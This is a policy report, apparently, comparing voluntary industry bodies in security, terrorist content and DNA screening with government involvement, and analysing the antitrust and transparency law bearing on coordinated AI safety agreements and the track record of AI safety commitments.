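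GIFCT grew from four members in 2017 to 39 at the end of 2025. Seven joined in 2025, including TikTok, Snap, Roblox and Anthropic. X, formerly Twitter, left after eight years to concentrate on its own safety work, according to the forum. Khaleej Times had earlier carried a Sunday Times report that other members thought X's seat on the board undermined the forum's credibility because of Hamas material on the platform. The forum had 44 members in November 2026, according to GIFCT (2026).

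The advisory seats don't account for all of this growth. A European regulation that took effect in 2022 lets authorities order platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour, and Britain passed its Online Safety Act in 2023. Platforms facing those laws have good reason to want the database and advice that come with membership. Members don't necessarily use everything the forum offers. The forum names 23 services that use the database or are connecting to it, and TikTok is not among them.

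The companies have kept control throughout. Discord and Twitch won elected seats on the board for 2026, alongside Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, and the forum is adding another elected seat. It made dues compulsory in 2025, which reduces its dependence on the founders. It is also replacing the advisory committee with a council that it describes as more flexible and "expertise-driven". Governments have little formal power, since the board can redesign the body through which they advise it.

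### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories can order DNA by sending a company a text file with the sequence they want. The genomes of many dangerous viruses are public, so a customer could try to order parts of one. In 2009 five of the largest manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen orders in a common way. Members compare each sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a worrying match, they check who the customer is and why the customer wants the DNA before deciding whether to fill the order.

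The US health department was drafting guidance at the same time and issued it in 2010 as voluntary best practice. The government and the consortium influenced each other, since officials could see what companies were already able to do and the consortium based its protocol partly on the guidance. The guidance was in some respects less strict than members' existing practice, because it concentrated on a federal list of dangerous agents while the consortium checked a wider set. Official backing gave the industry a respectable minimum standard, but a company that ignored it faced no penalty.

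The consortium updated its protocol in 2017, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), but the government did not finish revising its guidance until 2023. The last stage alone took about 18 months. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a draft in April 2022, took comments for 60 days and issued the final text in October 2023, according to its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023). Over those years, the price of synthetic DNA fell, and small machines that let a laboratory print its own DNA came onto the market.

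The White House then tried to get suppliers to follow the guidance. On 29 April 2024 it published a framework under which scientists with federal life-science funding could buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from suppliers that screened. This is much like the contract condition for armed guards, except that the government sets the terms for its grant-holders' purchases as well as its own. Suppliers did not have to comply, but those that refused would lose a large group of customers.

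ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) identified the main weakness as suppliers certifying their own compliance. ARI, an American advocacy group, wanted outside audits and "red-teaming", in which testers place suspicious orders to see whether a company notices. There was good evidence that such tests were necessary. In an FBI-approved exercise, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped the DNA, a problem that paperwork would not have revealed. The companies had broken no rule, because the fragments were harmless by themselves and the law did not restrict them.

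On 5 May 2025, within weeks of the date the funding condition was due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. In September 2026 the government's page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, still carried a notice that it would be updated when a new version was available. The old framework had also scheduled a harder requirement for 13 October 2026, when companies would have to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a list. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the guidance companies needed for this had not appeared.

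A new policy arrived in November 2026, about eighteen months after the order, and again applies to federally funded science. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns for stronger biosecurity, calls the system workable in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* A private buyer with no federal grant can still use a supplier that does not screen, and only Congress can close that gap. A Senate bill of January 2026 would have the commerce secretary require all gene-synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, but Congress has not passed it.

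Many manufacturers want the law. Jason Gammack, who runs one, describes the consortium's protocol in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* as useful but "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips it may win the business. Gammack has a commercial interest in his competitors bearing the same costs, but he may still be right, because a dangerous order needs only one careless supplier. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal of having more than 80% of providers screen both orders and customers by 2030. The consortium began seventeen years before that goal was set, which suggests that voluntary screening has spread slowly.

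### What the backing changed

| | Private security | Terrorist content | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of backing | Contract conditions, Swiss law and grants | Advisory seats | Guidance, then a condition on research funding |
| Membership | About 135 companies in 2013, 177 in 2025 | 4 companies in 2017, 44 in 2026 | Five founders, later a few dozen, with many suppliers outside |
| Strictness | Certification for full members, and a complaints process | Wider categories, with each company deciding what to remove | A voluntary minimum, and self-certification under the 2024 framework |
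| Speed | Nearly three years from code to association, eleven to the first amendment | A working crisis procedure within seven months of Christchurch | Thirteen years from the first guidance to its revision |

Contracts did the most to make rules stricter, because a buyer can refuse a company that has no certificate. They did less to increase membership. The association had fewer companies in 2022 than at its launch, and it grew again when private clients began asking companies to be members and it became possible to join as an affiliate. The counter-terrorism forum grew faster, but its entry requirements are less demanding than a field inspection, and its growth coincided with new laws.

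How quickly each body acted depended heavily on who had to agree. After Christchurch, the companies had strong reasons to hurry, and they could write a procedure for live-streamed attacks without a vote by any government. They used it in October 2019, when a gunman attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany. The security association needs its three groups to agree, and its members did not amend the code until December 2021. It now has to decide how to cover drones and artificial intelligence, which a student research project for the association recommended adding in 2025. DNA guidance moved slowly because one government department was revising its own document, while the industry could change its protocol at any time.

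None of these comparisons isolates the effect of government backing, because the security guard, online video and DNA industries differ, and governments chose how to support each body partly based on what they could do. The State Department could set conditions for guards because it hires them. Governments don't have the same leverage over YouTube because they buy little from it.

### Does it pay to start private?

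The usual argument for starting without a government is that companies can try out rules quickly and drop the ones that fail, and officials can then adopt the ones that work. DNA screening gives this argument some support. By the time the US government wanted to attach conditions to research grants, manufacturers had been screening orders for fifteen years and knew what it cost. The counter-terrorism forum had a working database before any government joined its committee.

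Private security is a poorer example of governments backing an existing body than it first appears. Switzerland was involved from the first draft, and the State Department announced its contract plans before the association opened. Companies deciding whether to pay the first year's dues already knew that a large customer intended to ask for membership. The association had the strictest checks on its members of the three bodies, and also the most government involvement at the start.

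The other two had to wait for official backing and could not have known how long it would take. Suppose there is a one in ten chance each year that a government will back a voluntary rule. The average wait is then ten years, and there is a 35% chance that companies will still be waiting after ten. During that time, only careful companies bear the cost of following the rule. If they lose enough business, they may weaken the rule or leave, and a government would then have less to adopt. Gene-synthesis companies waited about fourteen years for the funding condition, lost it almost as soon as it was due to apply, and waited another eighteen months for its replacement.

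Governments sometimes back a body only after a disaster. They took a serious interest in the counter-terrorism forum because the Christchurch attack had killed 51 people and the video had spread widely. Waiting for a similar disaster is a poor plan for other bodies, though it helped that the forum already had a database.

A government that backs an existing body also backs rules written by its first members, who may favour checks that they already perform. Once officials treat a private body as semi-official, its choices carry more weight than anyone agreed to give them. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, sees industry support as one source of political momentum for American screening policy, but lists regulatory capture among the problems the policy has to deal with. The NGOs made a similar complaint about the counter-terrorism forum.

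Getting a dated promise from a buyer before the body opens is better than simply waiting. A department could announce that in two years it will buy only from certified members, provided that outside auditors do the certifying and any company meeting the standard can join. Companies would then know what they would get for their early dues, and the conditions would offer some protection against the closed club that critics fear. The State Department's announcement in 2013 came close to this. Such a promise depends on the official who makes it, so promises from several buyers are safer than one, and a statute such as the Swiss one is safer still.

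Government purchasing would probably influence frontier AI developers less than guard companies, because most of the developers' revenue comes from businesses and consumers. A developer could give up a federal contract more easily than a company whose main business is guarding embassies. Private buyers might add to the pressure, as mining companies have done for ICoCA. Banks and hospitals that buy AI models could ask for the same certificate as the government, and would still have reason to do so after an election.

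## What does the law change when officials take part?

Guard companies, clothing brands and DNA manufacturers made agreements that were mostly about how to do their work. AI developers may want to agree to delay a product, which is much riskier under American law. An official's participation seldom removes that risk and can add duties, such as opening the meeting to the public. Only a statute reliably protects companies, and the most protective one requires a lot of paperwork.

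### Why a joint delay is risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever their effects, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a promise among AI laboratories to slow down could count as an output restriction. A court would be more likely to allow an agreement in which laboratories paid for safety research together but set their own release dates.

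Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had stopped its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition led to dangerous buildings. The Court said that Congress had chosen competition, and judges could not exempt an industry because they thought competition was bad for it. Companies can still argue that a safety standard helps competition, for instance by letting customers compare products, but it isn't enough to argue that less competition makes the public safer.

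Judges also know that companies abuse safety rules. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the private association that wrote the National Electrical Code and vote at its annual meeting to keep cheaper plastic conduit out of the code. They won by four votes, and a plastics company sued. The steel companies argued that they had only been lobbying, since many states and cities adopted the code as law, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1988. The largest members of an AI standards body would have similar opportunities, and a government's later adoption of their rules might not excuse how they got those rules passed.

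On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow AI development. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they date most of the coordination to 12 September. That day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself, but object to the companies agreeing to do so together.

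Public replies to an essay are weak evidence of an agreement. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give independent evaluators access, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), but the post named no model or date. The subscribers must also show that they were harmed. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a separate case in which a judge dismissed consumers' claims over Google's search deals because they had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available. AI subscribers may struggle to prove that a better model would have reached them sooner. Even a failed suit is expensive to defend, though, and can force companies to hand over their emails.

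The subscribers do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. They would have little legal basis to object, because courts have long protected joint lobbying. Competitors may therefore jointly ask an official to order a delay, but they risk a lawsuit if they agree on the same delay among themselves, even if the official is present.

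### What an official can approve

In the 1930s the major American oil companies bought surplus petrol from small refiners to support the price. They said federal officials had known about the scheme and encouraged it. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that this would not have protected them, because Congress had set out a procedure for approving such schemes and the companies had not used it. Similarly, an official who urges AI companies to delay a model today cannot exempt them from antitrust law.

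States have more freedom to replace competition with regulation, provided that the state clearly declares that policy and its officials actively supervise the private parties who carry it out. In 2015 the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, act against North Carolina's dental board, because practising dentists controlled the board and no state official reviewed its decision to drive out cheaper teeth-whitening services.

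A company can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which says whether the department currently intends to sue. The clothing companies in the White House's sweatshop talks got reassurance of this kind in 1996. But the department can change its mind, and the letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. A letter can also take months, although during the Covid-19 pandemic the antitrust agencies promised to answer urgent requests within seven days of receiving the information they needed.

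The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives limited protection from antitrust liability. Competitors who notify the government of a joint research venture are judged under the rule of reason and, if they lose, pay the plaintiffs' actual losses instead of triple that amount. The act suits a shared laboratory for testing models, but it generally doesn't cover an agreement to restrict the sale of products that each company developed separately. It also limits the damages a standards organisation might owe, but not those owed by competitors who sit on its committees.

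### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei wrote that the government did not need to take part in the companies' talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. By October, AI companies were seeking a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

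Speaking personally on 15 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because together these could protect them from new competitors (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made much the same complaint.

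Two days later Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department's third-ranking official, was more welcoming. He said that any laboratory with a concern could have a meeting, but that none had asked for one. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* also reports that the administration was considering whether to update its guidance on sharing cyber threat information so that it covers AI.

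Two former antitrust enforcers from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, argued that existing laws dealt with dangerous or untested products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said companies "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products, and that antitrust law didn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety.

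The guidance Woodward had in mind dates from 2014, when the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could generally share technical details of cyberattacks, such as the signature of a piece of malicious software, without breaking antitrust law. They were not to share prices, output or business plans. An article on Mondaq suggests that similar guidance could cover vulnerabilities in AI models, incident reports and defensive techniques. The same reasoning does not extend to release dates and training budgets, which competitors would discuss if they wanted to stop competing.

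Much of the disagreement comes from people using "safety cooperation" for two different activities. Khan, Kanter and OpenAI's lobbyists are probably right that companies can share a warning about a dangerous flaw without an antitrust exemption, but that doesn't settle whether they could jointly hold back a product. Most of the antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) wanted guidance or review letters rather than an exemption. One doubted that agencies or courts could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition.

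The history of cyber threats also partly supports companies that want a statute. In 2015, a year after the agencies said sharing was generally lawful, Congress exempted it anyway. Guidance can persuade a judge, but it can't prevent a subscriber from suing. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a similar exemption in 2026 for information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. As described there, the exemption would cover warnings but not a joint delay.

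### Agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, can cover a joint delay. It gives companies a defence against federal and state antitrust claims for what they do under a voluntary agreement that the president has initiated. The text on govinfo sets out a long procedure:

1. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for the president, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. An official acting for the president needs the attorney general's approval before consulting companies.
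2. Companies and officials draft the agreement under published rules. The attorney general and the FTC chairman, or their delegates, attend. The government normally announces each meeting at least seven days ahead and keeps a full transcript.
3. The official in charge certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general must also find in writing that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose.
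4. The agreement lasts five years and can be renewed. The government can end it at any time.

The companies must prove that they stayed within the agreement, and the defence fails unless an official authorised and actively supervised it. According to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*, no court has published a decision on the scope of the protection. The second Trump administration has used the procedure for nuclear fuel and, in June 2026, for munitions.

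Both uses were meant to increase supply, whereas an AI delay would restrict it. A president could probably still describe a model that attacks power stations as a defence problem. The attorney general's finding might be harder to get, because Woodward had suggested that ordinary antitrust law left enough room for safety cooperation. But he was talking about cooperation in general, and ordinary law might not allow a specific delay.

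### Open meetings and open records

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when the government, seeking collective advice, sets up or controls a group that includes outsiders. The group needs a charter, a fair balance of viewpoints and a federal official at its meetings, which must normally be open to the public. Officials don't trigger the act by asking several companies for their separate opinions. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the act didn't cover an independent bar association committee that the Justice Department regularly consulted about judges, so a private AI body can advise the government without falling under the act.

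These duties slow a body down, because officials have to find members, write the charter and announce meetings, usually 15 days ahead. Companies may also say little about a security flaw in public, which is why Homeland Security exempted its now-ended infrastructure council from the act. But openness and balance give outsiders some reason to trust the advice. In 2020 a federal judge found that a presidential commission on policing had broken the act because all its members came from law enforcement. He stopped its work and later let it publish its report only with a notice of the violation. Critics could bring a similar case if a president asked four AI companies and nobody else for joint advice on safety rules.

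Under Section 708, an advisory committee that helps develop an agreement must include representatives of the public and generally follow the 1972 act. According to a text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a 1991 amendment exempts activity under an approved agreement from that act. Officials can also close meetings on sensitive subjects.

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request a federal agency's records, including a company's report of a near miss. The act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and in 2019 the Supreme Court made that exemption easier to use by ruling that companies need not prove that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. A 2002 law also protects information about critical infrastructure that companies voluntarily give to Homeland Security. Neither law stops Congress from demanding the documents. A cautious company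 may therefore describe an incident to an official in person and leave no written record, so the official's successor may never learn of it.

### When pressure becomes coercion

An official may try to persuade a private body, but the First Amendment limits the use of threats to suppress speech. After a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, allegedly told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that such conduct would be unconstitutional if the National Rifle Association could prove it. To distinguish persuasion from threats, courts consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power, whether the listener saw a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. An appeals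 court later ruled that Vullo was immune from damages.

People whom the pressure harms indirectly have more difficulty suing. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that they could not sue, because they had not shown that officials caused particular removals or were likely to do so again. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts. Someone whose video was removed after an official spoke to the counter-terrorism forum would face the same problem.

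A company under direct pressure could trace the harm much more easily, but it may not want to sue a government that can grant or refuse it contracts. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Friday deadline to allow unrestricted military use of its models or lose its contract, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, according to WTOP News' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk, according to Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*. The act that the Pentagon threatened to use against a company for keeping its safeguards can also shelter a safety agreement.

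Courts have not settled how far *Vullo*'s protection of speech covers a model's design or release date. An official who warns that an unsafe model may break a safety law is doing an ordinary part of the job. The legal risk is greater when an official uses an unrelated power, such as export licensing, to make a private body change what a model may say.

### Suing over a broken promise

A company that publicly promises to test its models and doesn't may be violating the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. The FTC can treat a misleading promise as deceptive if it is likely to affect what people buy. The commission has brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in voluntary privacy schemes between the United States and Europe.

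The remedy is weak. For a first violation, the FTC usually gets an order to stop. If the company then breaks the order, the FTC can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's quickest way of getting money back for consumers. Private citizens can't sue under the FTC Act. A promise to "work towards" safety is too vague to enforce, and a company can often escape a clear promise by announcing that it has changed its policy.

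State law sometimes goes further. In 1998 the activist Marc Kasky sued Nike in California over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike argued that the statements were part of a political debate, but the state's supreme court let the case proceed. Nike settled in 2003 by paying $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, which came out of the White House sweatshop talks. The next year, California voters limited such suits to people who had lost money or property.

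An official's involvement has mixed effects on whether a company can be held to a promise. A White House ceremony, for example, puts the promise on the public record, but the company can argue that it made the promise to the government and that no customer relied on it.

### One agreement by three routes

Suppose four AI companies find that their next models may be able to break into hospital networks without human help. They want to agree not to release such a model until an outside tester has approved its safeguards.

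| | Private talks | Talks that an official convenes | Section 708 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust protection | None | None from the official's presence | A defence for actions within the agreement |
| Public access | None required | Open meetings if the group gives the government collective advice; records open to requests | Notices and transcripts, with exceptions for secrets |
| Likely time | Weeks | Weeks, or months with a review letter | Months |
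| Who can end it | The companies | The companies | The companies by leaving, or the government |

Private talks are the quickest option, but subscribers could sue. If 10 million subscribers each lost $1 a month during a six-month delay, the damages would be $60 million. Courts triple antitrust damages, so the total would be $180 million, and one company could have to pay all of it. The four companies would do better to share their evidence of the danger and each decide alone what to release. But a company that waits then can't be sure that the others will too, and they wanted an agreement to get that assurance.

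If a Commerce Department official convened the talks, the Justice Department might be less inclined to sue, but the subscribers' claim would be largely unchanged. The advisory committee law probably wouldn't apply if the official negotiated what the four companies themselves will do, but it might if the official asked them to recommend a rule for the whole industry. The official would also have to avoid hinting at unrelated penalties for a company that refused.

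A section 708 agreement would give the four developers a strong defence if they kept to its terms. Officials used the procedure in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies. Getting from the president's delegation of power in March to an agreement in August took nearly five months, even in an emergency and with rules already in place. Until an agreement was reached, a company with a dangerous model ready to launch would have to delay it voluntarily. The agreement also couldn't bind a fifth developer that didn't join.

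### The same agreement in Europe

Section 708 offers no defence under European law, and all four companies would presumably want to sell in the EU. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty expressly covers agreements that limit "technical development". It also covers looser coordination, and Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes that the European Commission can act on an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

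In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The three companies could lawfully discuss technical problems, but they had used those discussions to hold back a better product.

European law recognizes some public benefits more clearly than American law does. An agreement can be lawful if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough of it in place. In 1999 the Commission allowed washing machine manufacturers to stop selling their least efficient models, counting the environmental gains as well as buyers' savings on electricity. The four AI companies could argue that they too were keeping a harmful product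 off the market, but they would have to rely on uncertain forecasts of harm, while the washing machine makers could point to measured electricity use.

Since 2004 companies have had to judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, but the Commission can give informal guidance on new questions. In Europe, as in America, an official's encouragement is generally no defence. Companies escape liability only if the law leaves them no choice. Early signs suggested that the Commission might not favour a joint delay. In September 2026 the EU's antitrust chief argued that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

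## How have AI safety bodies fared with and without governments?

The main AI safety bodies and codes founded between 2016 and 2025 asked companies to test their models, publish the results and warn one another of dangers. They did not ask companies to delay a product together, so they mostly avoided the antitrust problem. Governments had no seat in two of them, convened three and had seats in another two.

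| Body or code | Government's role | Who decides | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI (2016) | None | A board drawn from companies and non-profits | Guidance for developers and a database of AI incidents |
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | None | AI companies | Technical reports and an agreement to share warnings |
| White House commitments (2023) | Convener | Each company for itself | Eight promises |
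| Seoul commitments (2024) | Convener | Each company for itself | Published safety frameworks |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Convener, and enforcer of the law behind the code | Independent experts drafted it and the European Commission approved it | A detailed code in three chapters |
| US AI Safety Institute Consortium (2024) | Runs it | A federal agency | Little that outsiders can see |
| Global Partnership on AI (2020) | Members | Governments | Reports and practical tools |

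### Companies on their own

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016, and Apple joined a few months later. The Partnership soon admitted universities, charities and campaigning groups, and at first companies and non-profits had equal numbers on its board. It mostly produces advice. In 2020 it launched a public database of AI incidents, which a separate organisation now runs. In 2023 it published guidance on releasing large models safely and a framework for labelling AI-generated images, audio and video. Companies that support the labelling framework write accounts of how they have applied it, which outsiders can examine, but members face no penalty for ignoring the rest of the Partnership's advice.

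Baidu, the only large Chinese company in the Partnership, left in 2020. That October, Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned because it had seen no sign that the Partnership was changing how its corporate members behaved. By then it also wanted outright bans on some uses of facial recognition, which companies selling the technology were unlikely to accept. Amnesty International made much the same complaint about corporate behaviour when it left the Voluntary Principles, where governments do vote. This weakness therefore doesn't seem to depend on whether a government is a member.

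The Frontier Model Forum has no campaign groups as members, so it cannot lose them. On 21 July 2023 seven companies promised the White House, among other things, to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards. Five days later four of them, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the Forum. No government belongs to it, but because the White House had just secured that promise, the Forum's record is a poor test of what companies do when left alone. However, the four must have begun planning before that week, and the promise may have described what they already intended. Public alarm about AI was also unusually high that year, after the release of ChatGPT and several open letters from researchers, and would have pushed both the White House and the companies to act.

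Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024. The members and some philanthropists finance a research fund of more than $10 million, and the Forum publishes technical reports on topics such as testing models for biological risks. Its most distinctive product is a March 2025 agreement to share warnings. All the member firms signed it, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

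The agreement covers three kinds of information: flaws in models, such as "jailbreaks" that get round a model's safeguards; attempts by outsiders to break into models or manipulate them; and new capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with chemical weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum also planned a trial of sharing with other frontier developers. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many warnings the companies exchanged or whether any company withheld an embarrassing one.

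Critics of the Forum say, correctly, that it cannot punish its members, since it issues recommendations and members have no rules to break. Penalties would carry risks, because competitors who penalise one another invite antitrust suits, and a company that feared a penalty might hide a flaw that the others needed to know about. But the same arguments could have been made for Responsible Care in the 1990s, and that code did not reduce pollution. In 2026 three of the Forum's founders were planning a separate body to write standards, which suggests that they did not expect the Forum to write them.

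Only companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but it also wants governments to act. Its May 2026 issue brief argued for clearer legal frameworks and protections so that companies could share information responsibly (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). The brief described developers voluntarily briefing officials about a new capability or early test results. A company-only body can arrange these briefings, but legal protection for the companies that give them has to come from a legislature.

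### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made their promises at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple signed in July 2024. There were eight commitments:

- testing models for dangers before release, with outside experts as well as staff ("red-teaming");
- sharing information about risks with other companies and governments;
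- protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model;
- rewarding outsiders who report flaws;
- marking AI-generated audio and images;
- reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do;
- researching risks to society;
- using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept them.

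*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether 16 companies had kept their eight commitments. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording, and counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two researchers separately made all 480 decisions and agreed on 363, about 76%. The whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree on about half, so 76% is respectable but not high. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague, since it is hard to say what counts as "advancing privacy".

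The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77%, Microsoft with 73%, and Amazon and Meta with 67% each. Apple came last with 13%. The worst results were for protecting model weights, where the average was either 17% or 23%, depending on whether Palantir received no points, as in the paper's text, or full marks, as in its tables.

Some of the points were easy to earn. All 16 companies got a point for publicly reporting their models' capabilities, which they would presumably have done anyway because it helps to sell a product. Marking AI-generated content had the highest average score, 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models received full marks, worth four of the 30 points.

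The scores also measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights. Actual compliance may therefore be better than 53%. It could also be worse, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any reasonable step, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. Meta, for example, earned its point on child protection for working with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

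### Early signatories, or frontier developers?

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The first group had two more months to publish documents, but both groups had more than fifteen months before the study's cut-off. Wang and colleagues thought the gap was more likely because the commitments suited the first group's business.

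The individual scores support them. Six of the first seven signatories were members of the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024, and those six averaged 74%. Inflection, the seventh, signed on the same day but scored 37%, below the September group's average. Microsoft had hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024, and Inflection was no longer competing to build the most capable models. Signing early evidently did little on its own to raise Inflection's score.

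Company size doesn't explain the gap either. Apple and Nvidia were among the most valuable companies in the world, yet Nvidia scored 50% while the much smaller Anthropic scored 80%. The six leaders were all trying to build the most capable models, which drew the most questions about safety from journalists, researchers and officials.

The Forum's members outscored the other ten companies by 34 points, but the gap may not be due to membership. Amazon and Meta had belonged for only seven months. The Forum also admits only companies that develop frontier models and show a commitment to safety, so its members were likely to score well anyway. In addition, one indicator nearly rewards membership itself, because companies earned the point by belonging to a closed forum that shares information about risks. All six members earned it, but only one of the other ten companies did. This difference accounts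 for about 3 of the 34 points.

The companies did poorly on the promise that most concerned the government, to share non-public information with it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point, and they earned it through separate agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which tested their models.

None of this establishes how the companies would have behaved if the White House had never called them. In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories about their progress, and she too found more movement on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, partly to make clear what they changed because of it. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025 but left the commitments in place, though nobody is required to check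 whether the companies keep them.

### A promise with a date

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments secured a promise that was easier to check. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of Abu Dhabi and Zhipu of China, as well as the large American developers. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting out what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

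METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, kept a list of the frameworks. In March 2025, ten of the original sixteen companies were on it, including xAI, which had published only a draft. The other six were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. Nvidia and Magic, which signed the commitments later, had also published frameworks.

Ten out of sixteen is about 63%, but the Seoul summit didn't prompt all ten frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had theirs when they arrived. Six of the other seven companies published theirs within about two weeks of the Paris summit. That timing is better evidence of government influence than anything in the White House study, because it is hard to think of another reason for six companies in three countries to finish such a document at about the same time.

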